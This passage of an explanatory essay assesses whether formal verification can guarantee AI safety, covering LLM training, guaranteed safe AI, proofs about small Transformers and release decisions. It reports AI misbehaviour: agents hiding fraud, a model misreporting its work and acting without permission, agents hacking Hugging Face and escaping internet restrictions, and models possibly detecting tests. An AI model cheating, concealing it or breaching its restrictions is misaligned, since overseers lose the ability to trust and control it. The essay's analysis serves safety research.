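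Another option is to verify the actual code. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11 per cent of them and a wrong one for 3 per cent, and reached no verdict on the rest.

SMiLE's guarantee also does not fully account for rounding errors. Francobaldi and Lombardi allow for the optimiser's tolerances but leave that for future work.

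Some structural guarantees survive rounding. Clipping a dose to a fixed range only compares numbers, so the result stays in the range as long as the computer can store both limits exactly. A ReLU network without negative weights also stays monotone. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so each multiplication, addition and ReLU still preserves that order after rounding, provided that the computer adds the numbers in the same sequence each time.

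## Does the argument apply to large language models?

Francobaldi names GPT-3, an early large language model, among the great successes of data-driven AI. But the argument is about networks trained only for prediction quality, and developers no longer train language models that way.

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The first stage of training, pretraining, uses a huge collection of text, and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. This stage fits Francobaldi's description exactly. If a false belief is common in the text, a model with the lowest possible loss will repeat it, just as the best-fitting hiring model reproduces the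 recruiters' prejudice.

### Training on preferences and grades

Developers then train the model to give answers that people like. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. If r(x, a) is its score for answer a to prompt x, and people preferred a to b, the usual loss is

log(1 + e^(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

The loss on a pair of answers is about 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training then adjusts the language model to raise the average score of its answers. For some tasks, a program can grade the answers directly, for example by running tests on code.

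The objective therefore covers more than prediction quality, but it is still an average over examples. Suppose one answer in a million is disastrous and scores −1,000, while the rest score 1. That answer lowers the average by only about 0.001, so a slightly friendlier tone in the other answers could offset it.

A model trained on grades can also get a high score without doing what the graders wanted. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human preferences, gave three lectures on this danger in November 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) warns of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and people could not stop them. According to the host's introduction, the risk arises because training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and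 lie to get them. Fakti's news report *Paul Christiano* describes an example from the lectures in which agents reacted to penalties for fraud by concealing it better. Christiano has no quantitative model of the risk and describes any probability as a subjective opinion.

An objective that penalises cheating can still favour hidden cheating over honest work. Suppose cheating raises a model's score by 10 points, and a grader who notices it takes off 50. If the grader notices 40 per cent of the time, cheating loses 10 points on average. If the model hides it well enough that the grader notices only 10 per cent of the time, cheating gains 5 points on average.

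### Few labels, from people who disagree

Preference data are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported in 2022 that the people who compared its answers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. If every comparison has a right answer and each person independently misses it with probability e, the agreement rate is

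(1 − e)² + e²

which equals 0.73 when e is about 0.16, so roughly one label in six would be wrong. Majority votes could average out such mistakes. But some disagreements come from different values, and then there may be no right answer to recover.

The data are also scarce compared with what users can type. InstructGPT's reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts, while a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but many sensible prompts are unlike anything in the training data.

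More labels would not solve every problem. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that most kinds of data cannot identify a unique reward function, even in unlimited amounts. For example, a reward for true answers and a reward for convincing answers fit the labels equally well whenever the labellers judge correctly. When the labellers are mistaken, the reward for convincing answers fits better.

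### Answers that never come up in training

Francobaldi's point about algorithms applies almost unchanged to language models, because they are trained with the same gradient methods as other networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, which were about equally accurate but relied on gender to very different degrees.

Training on grades has a further limitation, since graders can only grade answers that the model produces. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a billion responses and graders see ten million, there is a 99 per cent chance that they never see a dangerous one.

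### Rules that nobody can write down

People want language models to be honest and harmless, but neither word has an agreed formal definition, so a verifier has no statement to prove.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the reader and the world. The same dose of a painkiller can help one reader and injure another who has liver disease, and the prompt may not mention the disease. A rule against advice that the model believes to be harmful avoids this difficulty, but checking compliance would require a reliable way to extract the model's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

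Developers could instead define a harmful answer as one that a trained classifier rates as harmful. This definition is exact, but a proof would cover only the classifier's ratings, and the classifier is another network trained on examples. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes often stop matching what people meant once a system optimises for them.

Even robustness is hard to define for text. Slightly brightening a photograph leaves the object recognisable, but changing one letter turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe", and a good model should respond differently to those two sentences.

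### Output formats and permitted actions

Other rules are easy to state, such as that the model must never print a certain password. No amount of ordinary training can guarantee that the model follows this rule. The model turns a score z for each token into a probability by dividing e^z by the sum of e^z over all tokens, and the result is always above zero. If the program can pick any token, every possible text has some chance of appearing, including the password.

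Changing how the program picks tokens can guarantee some properties of its output. Suppose the answer must be "yes" or "no", and the model gives 50 per cent to "yes", 30 per cent to "no" and 20 per cent to everything else. The program sets the probability of everything else to zero and rescales the rest, so it picks "yes" with a probability of 62.5 per cent and "no" with 37.5 per cent. The same method can force an answer into a fixed format, such as a prescription form, unless the program reaches a length limit before the form is complete. But the form can still contain a wrong dose, and a filter that blocks a password may not stop the model from printing it backwards.

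Rules about actions matter for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or a payment system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests proving that an agent can only operate within approved systems, or that a process can only read and write certain files. These proofs cover the ordinary software around the model, so they can hold whatever the model does. The rules still need care, because an agent limited to £100 per payment could make fifty payments of £99 unless the rule also limits the total.

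*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that monitoring agents while they run is the only approach with demonstrated use in real products. The guarantees from monitoring cover a single step or a short series of steps. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe result. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight before the monitor blocks the new booking.

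### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to prove things about harm as well as about outputs. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically what would happen as a result of the AI system's outputs
- a safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it does not

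The guarantee does not depend on how the system was trained, so a poor objective, bad data or a heuristic algorithm would not invalidate it.

Bak and Tran's analysis of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks is a small example of this structure. Its world model described how the aircraft move, and its specification ruled out near-collisions. But the other aircraft flies straight in that model, so the proof does not cover one that turns.

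People are harder to predict than aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should allow a range of human behaviour and that the proof should hold for all of it. Suppose a pedestrian is 6 metres from a car's path, and the world model allows any movement at up to 3 metres per second. Under that assumption, a car that passes in less than 2 seconds cannot hit the pedestrian. But the limit is too low for a sprinter, who could reach the car's path in time to be hit. A limit of 10 metres per second would cover nearly everyone, but the car would have to slow down far more often.

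The guarantee can also account for possible errors in the world model. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, the system stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 99 per cent for 10 steps but 37 per cent for 1,000.

### Do the world model and the specification hold up?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to mathematical models, not the world. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their guarantee did not cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, according to Dickson, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave most of it.

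Biology is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to limit the risk from machines that make DNA to order. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to people would take a simulation of the whole body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects more generally that using a world model replaces one problem with another, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality.

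This criticism is strongest against the most ambitious version of the DNA proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Comparing each order with a list of known sequences requires no model of the human body, although it would miss a dangerous sequence not on the list.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, answers both critics. It argues that a world model does not have to be exact, only sound, meaning that everything it rules out really is impossible. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor can also compare the predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup system if they diverge. The reply's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that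 represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but the reply acknowledges that the simulation has no certified limit on its error, so the example does not show that the simulation is sound.

Soundness seems achievable where people know firm limits, such as how fast a pedestrian can run, but nobody knows comparable limits on what readers will do with a chatbot's answer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still describes world models with formal guarantees as challenging to construct.

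ARIA, a British government agency, has funded a programme on these ideas since 2024. It dropped plans to develop specialised AI for the purpose because general models were improving so fast that it expected them to have many of the same abilities soon (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme now develops tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application.

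### Proofs about small trained Transformers

Some researchers try to prove properties of a language model's weights, starting with tiny models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies Transformers with a single attention layer, trained to find the largest number in a short list. A list of four numbers from 0 to 63 has about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. A list of ten has about 10¹⁸, which is too many to try in practice.

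An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. Suppose the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it to the output. A program can use the weights to check how strongly larger numbers outweigh smaller ones and how accurately the network copies each number. Most of these checks involve only one or two numbers rather than the whole list. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers turn their explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

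The main obstacle is the part of the weights that the explanation does not cover. A proof has to assume that the small deviations in this part all push the output in the worst direction. A hundred deviations of 0.01 could add up to 1, although independent random ones would typically add up to only about 0.1. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case assumption with a typical-case one, but the result would no longer be a formal guarantee.

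In a 2024 follow-up, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. For 45 per cent of the networks, they proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent, about three times faster than by trying every input. A bound below 100 per cent still allows errors. These networks are also tiny compared with large language models, which have billions of weights. Even the largest network in the 2026 verification competition had only 138 million.

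### What cheaper proofs would and would not change

AI systems are getting much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code written by people are enough to check a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. ARIA adds that a proof checker is harder to game than a set of tests, since the proof has to cover every case.

AI should make ordinary software easier to verify formally. A programme run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, showed years ago that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even when running on a helicopter. But according to Ammann, the effort of writing proofs has historically grown too fast for verifying large systems to be practical. If AI reduces that effort, verified software could restrict what a language model can access.

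Mistakes in the specification matter more when proofs are easy to produce. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule that its output must be sorted, so the rule must also require the output to contain the original items. AI can help write such rules, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that translations from ordinary language into formal language usually have correct syntax and often have the wrong meaning. For example, "Refunds only within 30 days" could become a syntactically correct formula that allows refunds only after 30 days.

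Better provers also cannot prove a false property, and most networks probably violate some of the rules people would like them to follow. Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so most experts would expect some true properties to require extremely long proofs, however good the prover is.

Another possibility is to replace the network with verified software written by AI. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a physicist, who can usually write a program to steer a rocket but cannot write down the procedure by which they recognise their own mother.

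### Deciding on a release without a proof

Developers of large language models rely mainly on tests and safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did poorly on alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent, according to a Reuters story published by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and stopping it from giving up too easily.

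Tests are good grounds for holding a model back but weaker grounds for releasing it. A single clear lie refutes the claim that a model never lies, whereas by the 3/n rule, a clean test is still consistent with rare failures, which add up over billions of uses. Choosing the tests carefully may not solve this, since ruling out every error in a Transformer can take exponentially many examples. The predecessor apparently deceived users at times too, so OpenAI was comparing failure rates, not establishing that either model would never fail.

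Test conditions may also differ from real use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A model might even detect a test and behave well only during it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company tries to allow for such failures. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, as well as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It also monitors models and restricts what they can access, so that if one safeguard fails, others can limit the harm. These requirements slow its releases.

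The restrictions have failed too. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to complete a cybersecurity test hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI said it had paused training on its most capable models after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot, according to Mint.

Engineers can precisely specify a ban on internet access, but not a requirement to be honest. A proof that no program inside the test environment can reach the internet would apply to any model, as long as the proof's assumptions about the hardware and network were correct. OpenAI tests its restrictions by having teams of its strongest models try to get past them, which can reveal gaps but cannot prove that none remain.
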